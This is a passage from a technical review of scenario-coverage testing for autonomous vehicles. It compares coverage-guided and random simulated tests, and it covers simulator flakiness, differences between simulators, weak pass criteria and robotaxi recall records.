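| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | 27% | 20% |

The guided method had more than twice the coverage but found no additional faults. It found slightly more faults per map, but the random method tested more maps in the same time. Multiplying maps by faults per map gives about 860 detections for the guided method and 980 for the random one.

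Even the small advantage per map may have had little to do with variety. To fill the grid, the guided method needed some maps with a long route to the target, so its runs lasted longer and gave the car more time to have an accident. The share of runs that showed a fault was 16 percentage points higher with the guided method for the two overtaking faults, and 3 to 6 points higher for the other five. Hawkins and Alexander think the difference was larger for the overtaking faults because a car on a long journey is more likely to have to overtake.

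A further experiment varied the effort from 200 to 2,500 candidate maps, which raised coverage from 38 to 68 per cent, and compared coverage with the percentage of runs in which a fault led to an accident. Coverage accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in that percentage (r² = 0.17). This doesn't rule out that higher coverage finds more kinds of fault, because a suite can double in size and expose two new faults while the percentage of failing runs stays the same.

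Hawkins and Alexander blame their results partly on the car, which had at least one accident in about a third of runs even without seeded faults. They had therefore picked seven faults that were easy to detect despite these crashes, and random tests detected them easily too. One in five random maps revealed all seven, so a tester could probably have found them all with a few maps.

The background accidents also inflated the counts. If a seeded fault was triggered harmlessly and the car then crashed for some other reason, the program still recorded the fault as found. A third of seven runs is 2.3, so up to about half of the faults recorded as found per map could be false detections like this.

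The cells also had weaknesses. Hawkins and Alexander chose the three distances mostly because they were easy to program, and none of them describes what the other cars do. They expect coverage to be more useful for a mature system, whose remaining faults appear only under several conditions at once or after a particular sequence of events, but their own car was too crude to test this.

*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) moves the comparison to the more realistic CARLA simulator. The ego vehicle meets one other car at a T-junction. It uses a single camera and a neural network to detect cars, and it brakes if one appears close and near the centre of the image.

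The two cars can meet in 12 combinations of routes. Eight further conditions, such as fog, rain and road friction, have six levels each. The coverage-based program counted how often it had used each value and favoured the least-used ones. The researchers ran 100 tests with each method for the original car, and another 100 for each of three seeded faults.

| Collisions in 100 runs | No seeded fault | Car needs 95% certainty to accept a detection | Car ignores vehicles away from the image centre | Car reacts only at very short range |
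|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 69 | 54 | 40 |
| Coverage-based | 30 | 58 | 51 | 37 |

Tahir and Alexander subtract the 30 background collisions, which leaves 39, 24 and 10 extra collisions for random testing and 28, 21 and 7 for the coverage-based method. They conclude that the two are about equally good at revealing faults. Random testing produced more extra collisions for each fault, but even the largest gap, 11, could be chance with only 100 runs. Both methods exposed all three faults, so the faults were again too easy to find to show which method is better.

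The two suites probably didn't differ much in coverage either. A suite of 100 random runs has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 12 route combinations. Crossing those 12 with all eight conditions gives 12 × 6⁸, or about 20 million cells, and neither suite could fill more than 100 of them. The experiment therefore mainly compared even testing with uneven testing.

Tahir and Alexander emphasise that testing route combinations evenly also gives steadier failure rates. Random generation gave some combinations so few runs that their failure rates were erratic, in some cases 100 per cent. The coverage-based method gave each combination about eight runs, which is still not many, since four collisions in eight runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16 to 84 per cent.

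The pattern was clearer for the weather and road conditions, with about 17 runs per level. Collisions became more frequent as standing water increased, which the researchers attribute to noise in the camera image, but they did not become more frequent on slippery roads. A developer could infer from this that improving the camera should come before improving the brakes. Random testing also showed the friction result, so a tester could have found it without the coverage method.

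### Measures that already include the failures

Neelofar and Aleti report a much stronger link between their measure and the number of failures, but much of that link comes from how they built the measure and chose the samples. They used the results of two existing sets of simulated tests. One had 28,964 scenarios for Apollo, where a failure was a collision or an unsafe distance. The other had 5,639 scenarios for a lane-keeping system, where a failure was leaving the lane. About 45 per cent of the scenarios in each set were failures.

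Their method describes each scenario by features such as speed or the number of right turns. A program searches for the combination of features that best predicts which scenarios failed. It then places the scenarios on a flat map, with similar ones close together and, as far as possible, the failures towards one side.

They took three measures from this map. The first is the total area the scenarios occupy. The second, coverage, is that area as a share of the area feasible scenarios could occupy. The third is the area in which failures outnumber passes. They drew 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios and correlated these measures, and several common measures of diversity, with the number of failures in each sample.

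| Measure | Correlation with the number of failures |
|---|---|
| Area where failures outnumber passes | Very high and statistically significant in both sets |
| Coverage of the map | Moderate, not significant |
| Total area | Very low |
| Distance between scenarios | Moderate to high, but not significant in both sets |
| Shannon index (variety and evenness of values) | Strongly positive in one set, negative in the other |
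| Compression distance and standard deviation | None, or not significant |

The only measure with a consistently strong correlation is defined using the test results. Neelofar and Aleti also fixed the share of failures in each sample in advance, from 5 to 75 per cent. As they replaced passing scenarios with failing ones, failing scenarios were bound to outnumber passing ones in more of the map.

In an invented example, the map is divided into four equal squares, which contain 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the failures and 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the passes, respectively. If failures make up 5 per cent of a sample, they are not the majority in any square. At 50 per cent they are the majority in two squares, and at 75 per cent in three. The measure rises from zero to three squares, although every sample covers all four.

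A tester also has to run the whole suite before calculating this area, so can't use it to predict which of two suites will find more failures. After the run, the tester could simply count the failures, though the area also shows whether they are spread over many kinds of scenario or bunched together.

The result for ordinary coverage is hard to interpret for the same reason. The researchers fixed the number of failures first, so covering more of the map could not increase the number of failures in a sample. The moderate correlation is therefore weak evidence both for and against coverage.

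A similar problem affects test selection. In *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Ali, Stocco and colleagues wanted a small test suite that a developer could rerun after each software change. They tested DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images, on 32,580 roads in the Udacity simulator. DAVE-2 left the road on 345 of them, about 1 in 94.

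Their program divides every road into straights, left bends and right bends. It groups bends that have similar shapes and that the car drove in a similar way, as measured by the variation in speed, steering and turning rate and by the average distance from the lane centre. The program selects up to three bends from each group and keeps the roads that contain them, so the reduced suite covers every group.

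The reduced suites were 89 per cent smaller on average. They kept 79 per cent of the failing roads according to the abstract, but 73 per cent according to the conclusion, which matches the average across the individual batches of tests. The reduced suites therefore miss about a quarter of the known failures, which testers would find only by running the remaining roads as well.

Most of the gain over random selection came from the driving data. In the batches from one road generator, with about 960 roads each, selecting by shape alone kept 170 roads and 18 per cent of the failures, about the same share as a random choice of 170 roads would be expected to keep. With driving data, the program kept 185 roads and 82 per cent of the failures. For the other two generators, selecting by shape alone kept 5 and 3 per cent of the failures, compared with about 2 per cent expected by chance. Adding driving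 data raised these shares to 70 and 65 per cent.

So covering every shape of bend was hardly better than chance at finding failures. But the driving data appear to come from the same runs in which the researchers counted the failures. A car that leaves the road is far from the centre of its lane, so the bend where this happens will look unusual in the data and may well get its own group. If it does, a program that picks from every group will pick that bend. Selecting tests this way is good for keeping known failures in a suite, but the result doesn't show that the suite would catch new ones.

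The researchers came closer to testing this by running a second network, Chauffeur, on the selected roads. On average, the two networks' failures overlapped by only 34 per cent. Ali and colleagues conclude that most failures depend on the particular model. Two versions of one model may share more failures than two different designs do, but the study didn't measure this.

Some of the comparisons with random testing also need correcting. In one batch, the method selected 147 of 973 roads and caught 45 per cent of the failures. The paper says that a random selection of the same size would catch 0.17 per cent, but the figure should be about 15 per cent, so the method caught about three times as many failures as random selection would. The paper also reports that the method found failures up to 95 times as fast as random testing, based on the first ten tests. But for one batch with 13 failures,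 it reports that the first ten tests found 87 per cent of them, which would be about 11 failures, more than the number of tests.

### When a generator aims for variety

A program can also create new tests with coverage as its target, instead of selecting from existing ones. Franco-Vivo compared six kinds of simulated pedestrian that a tester might use to create such tests. The pedestrians start on the pavements of a straight, two-lane, 99-metre road while a car drives along it. A test counts as "interesting" if a pedestrian enters the car's path while the car can still avoid a collision.

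The random pedestrian may take any available action at any time. For the constrained pedestrian, only the crossing time is random. A proximity pedestrian crosses once the car is within a set distance. Election pedestrians follow the same rule, but the group chooses one member to cross. The Q-learning pedestrian has learned by trial and error which actions bring a reward. The model predictive control (MPC) pedestrian plans several steps ahead, trying to get close to the car without spending long on the road or repeatedly changing direction.

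Franco-Vivo ran five sets of 100 tests for each kind, with between one and five pedestrians at a time.

| Pedestrian | Interesting tests, one pedestrian | Interesting tests, five pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | 22.8% |
| Constrained random | 5.6% | 29.8% |
| Proximity | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| Election | 11.2% | 34.0% |
| Q-learning | 16.0% | 40.2% |
| MPC | 14.1% | 37.0% |

Random pedestrians scored high on coverage of situations and far above those from the other generators on the range of actions they took, but they produced the fewest interesting tests. Choosing a generator by its range of actions would therefore have meant using the worst one for challenging the car. A pedestrian wandering on the pavement passes through many positions, but in most of them the car only has to keep driving.

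The comparison favours the random pedestrians in one way, because the simulator stopped each test as soon as it became interesting. If a Q-learning pedestrian stepped out after three seconds, the test ended there, while a random pedestrian could go on filling coverage cells until the end of the run. Producing interesting tests therefore lowered the coverage score. With five pedestrians, the share of interesting tests varied less between pedestrian types, and the Q-learning and MPC pedestrians covered more situations than the simpler directed types. Dividing coverage by simulated time would remove some of this distortion.

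The advantage of Q-learning over random behaviour also shrank as more pedestrians were added. Q-learning produced over four times as many interesting tests with one pedestrian, but less than twice as many with five. In a larger group, someone is more likely to step out at the right moment by chance.

These figures measure opportunities to find faults. They don't include whether the car passed, so they don't show whether the interesting tests exposed more faults, or more kinds of fault. It also matters whether the pedestrians behaved plausibly. The MPC pedestrians scored best on a measure of natural movement, but needed about twice as much computing time as the Q-learning ones.

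A better target would combine the pedestrian's action with the car's position. For example, the tester could define a cell as "pedestrian enters the road while the car is close enough to have to brake", so that wandering alone would not count. *WM-Cov* (2026) similarly counts pairs of features because failures often come from a combination of context and behaviour.

It is also unclear how high the target should be. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing research done with industry practitioners, leaves open how to set coverage targets and what level is realistic. Practitioners who took part in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reported no established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient.

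### Larger suites find more faults anyway

Researchers have studied the link between coverage and faults for much longer in ordinary software. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) randomly assembled 31,000 suites from developer-written tests for five large Java programs. Each suite had a fixed number of tests (3, 10, 30, 100 and so on). They measured each suite's code coverage and used mutants to measure how well it found faults. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change, such as a reversed condition, and a suite detects it if at least one test fails.

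"Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness" found a moderate to high correlation between coverage and the number of mutants detected when suite size was ignored. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was typically low to moderate. The paper concluded that coverage helps developers find under-tested parts of a program but should not be a quality target.

On this account, suite size is a confounder because adding tests raises both coverage and the number of faults found, even if coverage itself does not help find faults. Suppose every driving test has a 1 in 50 chance of exposing a fault, whichever cell it belongs to, and the tests fall at random into 100 equally likely cells.

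| Tests | Expected coverage | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% |

A graph of these figures would show a strong link between coverage and fault detection, even though the cells in this example are unrelated to the fault. The results for manoeuvre sequences and PhysCov are open to the same doubt. The S3C results are less open to it, because that experiment examined how well the cells separated different kinds of failure.

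Holmes later co-wrote a paper that disputes this treatment of size. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that size is not a confounder and that experimenters should not artificially hold it fixed. Large suites with low coverage and small suites with high coverage hardly ever occur in practice. If a developer adds tests until coverage reaches 80 per cent, the size of the suite depends partly on that target.

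They prefer to ask whether choosing tests by coverage finds more faults than choosing the same number at random. A tester with a limited budget needs this answer, regardless of how test suite size should be classified statistically. Hawkins and Alexander made this kind of comparison for driving, but gave each method equal computing time instead of an equal number of tests. Computing time matters because simulated drives are slow. On Tahir and Alexander's computer, 100 runs took about two and a half hours.

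An October 2026 replication, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen), found a much smaller effect of test suite size. Eleven language models wrote 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known real bugs, and a suite's size correlated only weakly with the share of bugs it found.

Models whose tests covered more of the code's branches also found more bugs. The correlation was 0.86, and it stayed the same when the researchers kept only ten tests per method. The 13 data points behind it include some models twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Among suites written by the same model, correlations were typically below 0.2. Branch coverage could therefore help somebody choose a model, but it was little help in choosing between two suites from that model.

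Zhao and colleagues think size mattered less because each of their suites tested a single method. A longer suite usually meant the method had more behaviour to check. In the 2014 experiment, by contrast, each extra test came from a pool for the whole program and was likely to reach a new part of it. Driving suites can be of either type. Extra runs at new junctions are like tests drawn from the pool, while extra runs of one difficult left turn are more like additional tests for one method.

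The correlation became weak when the researchers gave the models the buggy version of the code. The models often took the bug for the intended behaviour and wrote tests that required it. For example, one method in the code wrongly treated two identical texts as different because the program stored them in different formats. A model wrote a test that expected them to be different, so the test covers the faulty line but passes because of the fault. A driving test has the same weakness if its pass criterion is based on how the vehicle already drives.

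### Which faults coverage helps to find

Random testing did well in the two York experiments because the faults were easy to trigger almost anywhere. To see when a coverage-guided suite would do better, suppose a tester has 200 runs and a grid of 200 cells. The guided suite puts one run in each cell, while the random suite distributes its runs in whatever proportions the generator produces.

| When the fault appears | Chance that the guided suite finds it | Chance that the random suite finds it |
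|---|---|---|
| In 1 in 10 runs of every cell | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| In every run of a rare cell, which the generator reaches once in 1,000 runs | 100% | 18% |
| In 1 in 20 runs of that rare cell | 5% | 1% |
| In 1 in 20 runs of a common cell, which makes up 5% of random runs | 5% | 39% |

Coverage helps most when a fault depends on a rare condition and a cell isolates that condition. If the ADS always fails when a waiting bus hides the oncoming car, a suite with a cell for hidden cars will find the fault in one run. If the cell is defined only as "left turn with oncoming car", its single run will probably have a clear view and miss the fault.

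The guided suite does worse when a fault appears only occasionally in a common situation, because it tests that situation just once. Testers can guard against this by filling the grid first and then using the remaining runs to repeat common or dangerous cells. The table also assumes that a run in a chosen cell takes no more work than a random one. Hawkins and Alexander had to generate 20,000 maps to fill four fifths of their grid, although they saved time by simulating only the maps they needed.

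Testers therefore have to choose cells based on an idea of what causes failures. In the Udacity experiment, the shape of the bend was a poor guide to failures. In the MASON experiment, long distances helped to reveal overtaking faults, but only because they made overtaking more likely. A cell for overtaking would have been more direct. Testers can get ideas about causes from past crashes or known limits of the sensors, but to test whether the cells predict new failures, they have to define the cells before seeing the results.

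Neither York experiment could test the case where coverage should help most, a mature ADS whose remaining faults appear only when two or three conditions occur together. Such an experiment would have to give the guided and random methods the same simulation time and count the distinct faults each found rather than the failing runs, because one common fault can cause hundreds of failing runs.

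## Whether the simulator produced and checked the behaviour that was counted

A filled cell is evidence about an ADS only if the simulator produced the behaviour that the cell describes and the pass criterion correctly classified the vehicle's response. For example, a run meant to test a left turn at night in the rain, with a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing, is not evidence if the pedestrian never steps out or if the criterion passes an unsafe response.

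| What has to be true | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The tester requested the behaviour | The script sets the rain but leaves the scene in daylight |
| The behaviour occurred | The pedestrian stays on the kerb |
| It was physically and socially plausible | The pedestrian walks through a parked van, or strolls in front of a car that plainly cannot stop |
| The pass criterion judged the ego vehicle's response correctly | The ego vehicle makes an oncoming car brake hard, and the run passes because nothing collided |

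A tag copied from the test script shows only what the tester requested, while a tag calculated from recorded movement shows that the behaviour occurred, if the rule used to calculate it is correct. Neither tag shows whether the scene was plausible or whether anyone checked the response.

### Requested, realised and valid coverage

The difference between what the tester requests and what the simulator produces is largest in simulators built on world models. World models are generative AI systems that produce the scene during the run, in response to the ego vehicle's actions. The tester describes the wanted scene in a prompt, and the model may not follow it. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies and lists poor performance on under-represented data among the common problems. This is a problem for coverage because testers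 most need a generator for behaviour that is rare in recordings.

*WM-Cov* deals with this by keeping three sets of cells apart: those the tester requested, those that occurred in at least one run (realised cells), and those that occurred in at least one run that was plausible and not a duplicate (valid cells). It calculates three ratios from them:

requested-to-realised coverage = requested cells that occurred ÷ requested cells

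realised-to-valid coverage = valid cells ÷ all cells that occurred

valid coverage = requested cells that are valid ÷ requested cells

Suppose a tester requests 20 cells. Sixteen of them occur, along with four unrequested cells. Of these 20 realised cells, 12 are valid, including 10 that were requested. So 80 per cent (16/20) of the requested cells were realised, 60 per cent (12/20) of the realised cells were valid, and 50 per cent (10/20) of the requested cells were both realised and valid. A tester who tagged runs from the script would have reported 100 per cent coverage of the requested cells.

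Calculating the last two ratios requires a label for every run. Valid runs include failures of the ADS, dangerous events without a failure, and safe runs. A repeated failure counts once when the tester is measuring variety. A run doesn't count if the requested condition never occurred, for example if the simulator produced a daytime scene instead of a rainy night. Artefacts don't count either, such as an emergency stop caused by two pieces of the simulated map not connecting.

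The researchers tried part of this accounting on DriveArena, a simulator in which one program moves the traffic and a world model generates the camera images. They made 15 requests for each combination of two driving models (UniAD and VAD), six prompts and two run lengths, for a total of 360 requests.

| Driving model | Run length | Requests | Fully realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 5 seconds | 90 | 84 |
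| UniAD | 7.5 seconds | 90 | 58 |
| VAD | 5 seconds | 90 | 90 |
| VAD | 7.5 seconds | 90 | 72 |
| Total | | 360 | 304 |

The other 56 requests produced only partial runs. With one prompt for ordinary cloudy weather, UniAD gave no driving commands in any of the 7.5-second runs, so those recordings contain no evidence about how it drives. Another 80 requests used different routes, and 74 of them produced complete runs. The losses were heavier in the longer runs. This matters for a left turn because the vehicle may spend the first few seconds waiting for a gap.

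In this experiment, "fully realised" means only that the run finished with a complete recording. The researchers did not independently check whether the images matched the prompts, so a run requested as "night rain" could count as fully realised even if the generated street was dry. The 84 per cent is therefore a completion rate, and the true requested-to-realised coverage may be lower.

### Artefacts among the dangerous events

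The researchers labelled 1,219 events from TeraSim, a generative traffic simulator, to see how many dangerous-looking events are real evidence. They classed 230 as valid failures of the ADS, 299 as valid dangerous events without an ADS failure, and 690 (57 per cent) as artefacts. They then compared ways of choosing 100 events from this pool.

| Chosen by | Coverage score | Valid failures | Artefacts |
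|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24% | 15 | 55 |
| Coverage alone | 24% | 17 | 58 |
| Risk alone | 9% | 100 | 0 |
| Realism alone | 15% | 100 | 0 |
| *WM-Cov* | 23% | 99 | 0 |

Choosing by coverage alone admitted about as many artefacts as choosing at random. An artefact can fill an empty cell just as a genuine event can, so a program that rewards only new cells does not filter out artefacts.

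The *WM-Cov* selection did much better, but choosing by risk or realism alone also avoided every artefact. The advantage of *WM-Cov* over those two methods was wider coverage. Artefacts also seem to have been easy to avoid in this pool. It contains 230 collisions and 989 cases of hard braking, and the artefacts and dangerous events without a failure also total exactly 989. These totals suggest that every artefact was a case of hard braking. If so, selecting only collisions would have avoided them all.

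The researchers assembled a second, harder pool to imitate the output of a world model. Choosing by risk alone admitted 25 artefacts and found 61 valid failures, while *WM-Cov* admitted none and found 76. When they raised the share of misleading events in such pools from 10 to 55 per cent, choosing by risk admitted 67 artefacts in 100, up from about 26, while *WM-Cov* still admitted none.

That zero is partly a result of how the selection score is designed. The score adds points for risk, realism and new valid cells, and subtracts points for redundancy and high artefact risk. Events labelled as artefacts get a high penalty, so the program is very unlikely to choose them while better events remain. The comparison shows what a tester gains from correct labels, but it doesn't measure how easy those labels are to produce.

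The researchers audited the labels on 141 events. Exact agreement was only 41 per cent, compared with about 18 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were about which failures were duplicates, and the audit found no errors in the artefact labels. The artefact counts are therefore better supported than any count of distinct failures. However, the researchers reviewed the disagreements themselves, and they say the labels still need an independent audit.

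*WM-Cov* also has a stopping rule, which allows testing to end when recent runs have added almost no valid cells or new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, artefacts are few and no required cell is empty. The tester sets each threshold. In one trial on the imitation data, the rule stopped the *WM-Cov* selection after 66 events, compared with 109 for selection by coverage alone. A generator with little variety would also soon stop yielding new failures, so the rule is not very meaningful unless the list of required cells is demanding.

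### Runs that change when repeated

A simulator can fill a cell in one run and leave it empty in the next, even if the tester changes nothing. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without any change.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, tested whether CARLA, which runs on a game engine, produces identical results when a scenario is repeated, as it ideally would. They gave simulated cars and pedestrians fixed routes at a T-junction and ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times. Pedestrians alone followed practically the same path each time. The positions of two cars that did not collide varied by up to 3 centimetres (one standard deviation), and in a scenario where a car hit a pedestrian the variation reached 59 centimetres. The position of a second car,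 not involved in that collision, began to vary about five seconds later.

The researchers wanted repeated runs to vary by less than 1 centimetre, so that a near miss in one run could not become a collision in another. They achieved this by ending each run at the first collision and keeping the computer's load at or below 75 per cent. The load probably matters because a busy computer may carry out the same calculations in a different order. A tester who runs many simulations in parallel to fill cells quickly could easily exceed that limit.

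Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early check, 997 of 1,000 repeats were almost identical and the other three differed by about 10 centimetres. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 repeats would have roughly a 74 per cent chance of seeing no deviation.

Chance and colleagues did not include an ADS, and an ADS can turn a small difference in position into a different decision. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a trained driving model whose randomness they had controlled. The recorded violations differed between repeats in 40 scenarios (31 per cent). In one scenario, the ego vehicle reached a four-way stop as a red car arrived. In some repeats it crossed safely, in others it hit the car, and in others neither vehicle could move.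 It also got stuck and then pushed on, hitting both the car and a motorcyclist.

The 31 per cent may overstate how often verdicts changed, because the researchers compared the number of violations. A scenario with one collision in some repeats and two in the rest counts as flaky, though it fails every time.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati counted verdicts that changed when a test was repeated, in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023). They ran each test ten times in five set-ups and checked up to four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping clear of other vehicles. The table gives the result for whichever requirement was least stable.

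| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Tests that both passed and failed |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (separate modules) | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, lane keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |

The rates do not separate the simulator's effect from the driving system's, and open autopilots can themselves be inconsistent. The simplest task had the lowest rate, so a suite that adds other vehicles, weather and junctions to fill more cells may also become less repeatable.

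*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports discarding the 1 to 5 per cent of tests that were flaky, and *SensoDat* (2024), which describes a large set of simulated road tests, warns that a flaky result need not come from a bug in the vehicle's software. But when Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests, they found only one physically impossible scene, in which the streets disappeared. In 11 other tests the vehicles became unstable, for example by spinning round, and in the remaining 28 the repeats differed slightly and each looked like normal driving. Discarding all 40 would have removed real evidence, probably including cases close to the limit of what the vehicle could handle.

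Repeating tests also exposes more failures. With Pylot, running each test once exposed 19 in which the vehicle came too close to another, while running each ten times exposed 66.

Repeating the same test can inflate the coverage score. If a behaviour occurs in 30 per cent of runs, a single run has a 30 per cent chance of filling its cell, and ten runs have a 97 per cent chance. Reporting "occurred in 3 of 10 runs, passed in 2 of those 3" would be much more informative than a tick in the cell.

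### From one simulator or driving model to another

A repeatable simulator can still be wrong. Osikowicz and colleagues found no differences across ten repeats of 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. But those scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists, so the identical results don't show how a vehicle treats someone on a crossing.

Researchers can measure how much the choice of simulator matters by running the same driving software in two of them. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) did this for 592 scenarios in their paper *SimFusion*. Their detailed simulators modelled the vehicle's physics closely, and one also generated lidar readings. The simple ones simplified the vehicle's motion and gave one of the two driving systems the exact positions of obstacles.

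The simple and detailed simulators gave the same result in 79 per cent of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62 per cent for the other, FrenetiX. Most of these matching results were passes. Only 1.7 per cent of all scenarios, about ten of the 592, failed in both simulators. When the results differed, the scenario had usually passed in the simple simulator and failed in the detailed one.

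In one scenario, another car cuts in ahead of the vehicle being tested. Six searches in the simple simulator ran 3,675 tests without finding one failure that also occurred in the detailed simulator. Six searches in the detailed simulator ran about half as many tests and found an average of 129 failures each. A team using the simple simulator could have filled every coverage cell for this scenario and concluded that the vehicle handled it perfectly.

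Sorokin and colleagues trained a program to predict where the two simulators would agree, so that testers could use the slower, detailed one only for the remaining scenarios. This method found about twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time, but it still missed some. When the researchers used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of tests that had passed in the simple one, 20 per cent failed for emergency braking and 16 per cent for FrenetiX.

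The verdict can change even more when the driving model changes along with the simulator. Ali's doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, introduces OpenCat, a converter that moves the SensoDat roads from one simulator to another. The converted roads had almost exactly the same shape as the originals. In the original tests, BeamNG's built-in driver passed on 61 per cent of the 32,580 roads. DAVE-2, the camera-based steering network from the road-selection experiment, passed on 98 per cent of them in the Udacity simulator.

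| | Original tests | Converted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | BeamNG | Udacity |
| Driver | Rule-based, knows the road ahead | Neural network, sees camera images |
| Passed | 19,926 | 32,035 |
| Failed | 12,654 | 545 |

(The 545 include invalid roads on which the test could not start.)

Any coverage measure based on road shape would give both sets of tests the same score. Yet most of the more than 12,000 roads that looked difficult in one setting were easy in the other. Ali concludes that a test's difficulty depends on the driver and simulator as well as the road, so old pass and fail labels are a poor guide to a new system.

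The experiment cannot show which change mattered most. BeamNG models tyre slip and how the car's body bends, while Udacity uses simpler physics that make a car easier to control. Ali also names differences in lane-keeping tolerance as a possible cause. Running both drivers in both simulators, with the same limit for leaving the lane, would separate these effects.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes trusting a result more when two simulators both produce it. This can filter out artefacts that appear in only one simulator. It works less well if one of the two omits the part of driving that causes the failure. For example, a simulator that supplies the exact position of every pedestrian cannot reproduce a failure to detect one. In the experiment by Sorokin and colleagues, keeping only the failures that occurred in both simulators would have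 discarded most of those found with the detailed simulators.

None of these comparisons included a real car on a track or road, so they show how much simulators differ from each other but not how much they differ from reality. *SensoDat* notes that simulated and real drone tests have diverged. Song and colleagues point out that EU approval rules require manufacturers to validate the simulation tools they use.

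A developer can check whether simulated results hold in the real world by repeating a sample of the tests on a track, using a dummy as the pedestrian. The sample should include tests that passed, because repeating only the failures shows how many were artefacts of the simulator but not which dangers it missed. The sample also has to be large, since a few passes cannot rule out a rare failure.

### What counts as a pass

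Even when the behaviour is real and the simulator is accurate, a test that checks only for collisions can miss dangerous driving.

Suppose the ego vehicle starts its left turn when an oncoming car is 25 metres from the point where their paths cross. At 50 km/h, the oncoming car would reach that point in 1.8 seconds, but the ego vehicle needs 3 seconds to get clear. The simulated driver of the oncoming car reacts after half a second and brakes at 5.3 m/s², almost to a standstill, so the ego vehicle gets clear just in time.

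| Pass criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing collides | Pass |
| The ego vehicle also obeys the lights, uses the right lane and arrives on time | Pass |
| No other driver has to brake harder than 3 m/s² | Fail |
| The ego vehicle yields to any oncoming car close enough to be a hazard | Fail |

The run fills the cell for "left turn with oncoming car" and passes the collision check, although the ego vehicle has broken the rule on yielding. The pass also depends on the simulated oncoming driver reacting unusually quickly. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would crash, because only about 4 metres would be left and no ordinary car could stop in that distance at that speed. A collision-only criterion therefore partly tests how well other drivers avoid the ego vehicle.

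A longer list of criteria can still miss relevant behaviour. Osikowicz and colleagues used eight criteria from a popular CARLA benchmark: three kinds of collision, leaving the lane, running a red light, running a stop sign, blocking other vehicles and running out of time. None directly covers making another driver brake hard.

The software that applies a criterion can also be faulty. In another of their scenarios, the ego vehicle drove through a street barrier in every repeat because of a bug, but CARLA recorded anywhere from zero to five collisions per repeat. A collision-only criterion would have passed the vehicle in the repeats with zero.

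Failure criteria also vary between scenarios. Sorokin and colleagues counted a failure in the emergency-braking scenario if the vehicle was still moving when it came too close to the pedestrian. In the cut-in scenario, a failure meant that the two vehicles were less than half a second from colliding. For FrenetiX, it meant coming within half a metre of another vehicle or stopping more than 2 metres short of the goal. Each criterion may suit its scenario, but passes in different cells do not mean the same thing. The criterion also affects how repeatable a test appears. In the BeamNG tests by Amini and colleagues, the share of tests with mixed verdicts ranged from 22 to 74 per cent depending on the requirement.

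Human reviewers can catch problems that a fixed rule misses, such as a legal but frightening turn. However, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* cautions that experts' verdicts depend on their experience and can be subjective. A braking limit is more consistent, but it would also fail the ego vehicle when the oncoming driver was speeding or braked for some other reason. A tester could use the limit to pick out runs and have a person decide who was at fault.

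A stricter measure of coverage would count a cell only after a run has been checked against every rule that applies to it. For example, a suite might fill all 60 of its cells, 45 of which involve a duty to give way, but check only for collisions. Its coverage would be 100 per cent if the tester counted every filled cell, but at most 25 per cent (15 of the 60) if only cells with a complete check counted.

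## Crashes, recalls and service failures of deployed vehicles

The record of a deployed vehicle's failure can point to a behaviour that its developer's tests missed or misjudged. The best records come from accident investigators and from the reports that manufacturers in the United States must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they recall a product over a safety defect. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before filing the report. Every vehicle on the same release shares its faults, so the number recalled depends more on the size of the fleet than on the seriousness of the fault. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, listed 444 vehicles in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). By November 2026, a recall of its whole fleet covered 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important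 Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Developers seldom publish which behaviours they tested, so outsiders usually have to infer gaps in testing from failures. These inferences can be wrong, because the developer may have tested the behaviour often, but with a weak pass criterion or before a software release that changed how the vehicle drives. Recall reports don't always help. In four from 2025 and 2026, Waymo left the box for the cause blank or marked it "not reported", and any explanation is in the description of the defect.

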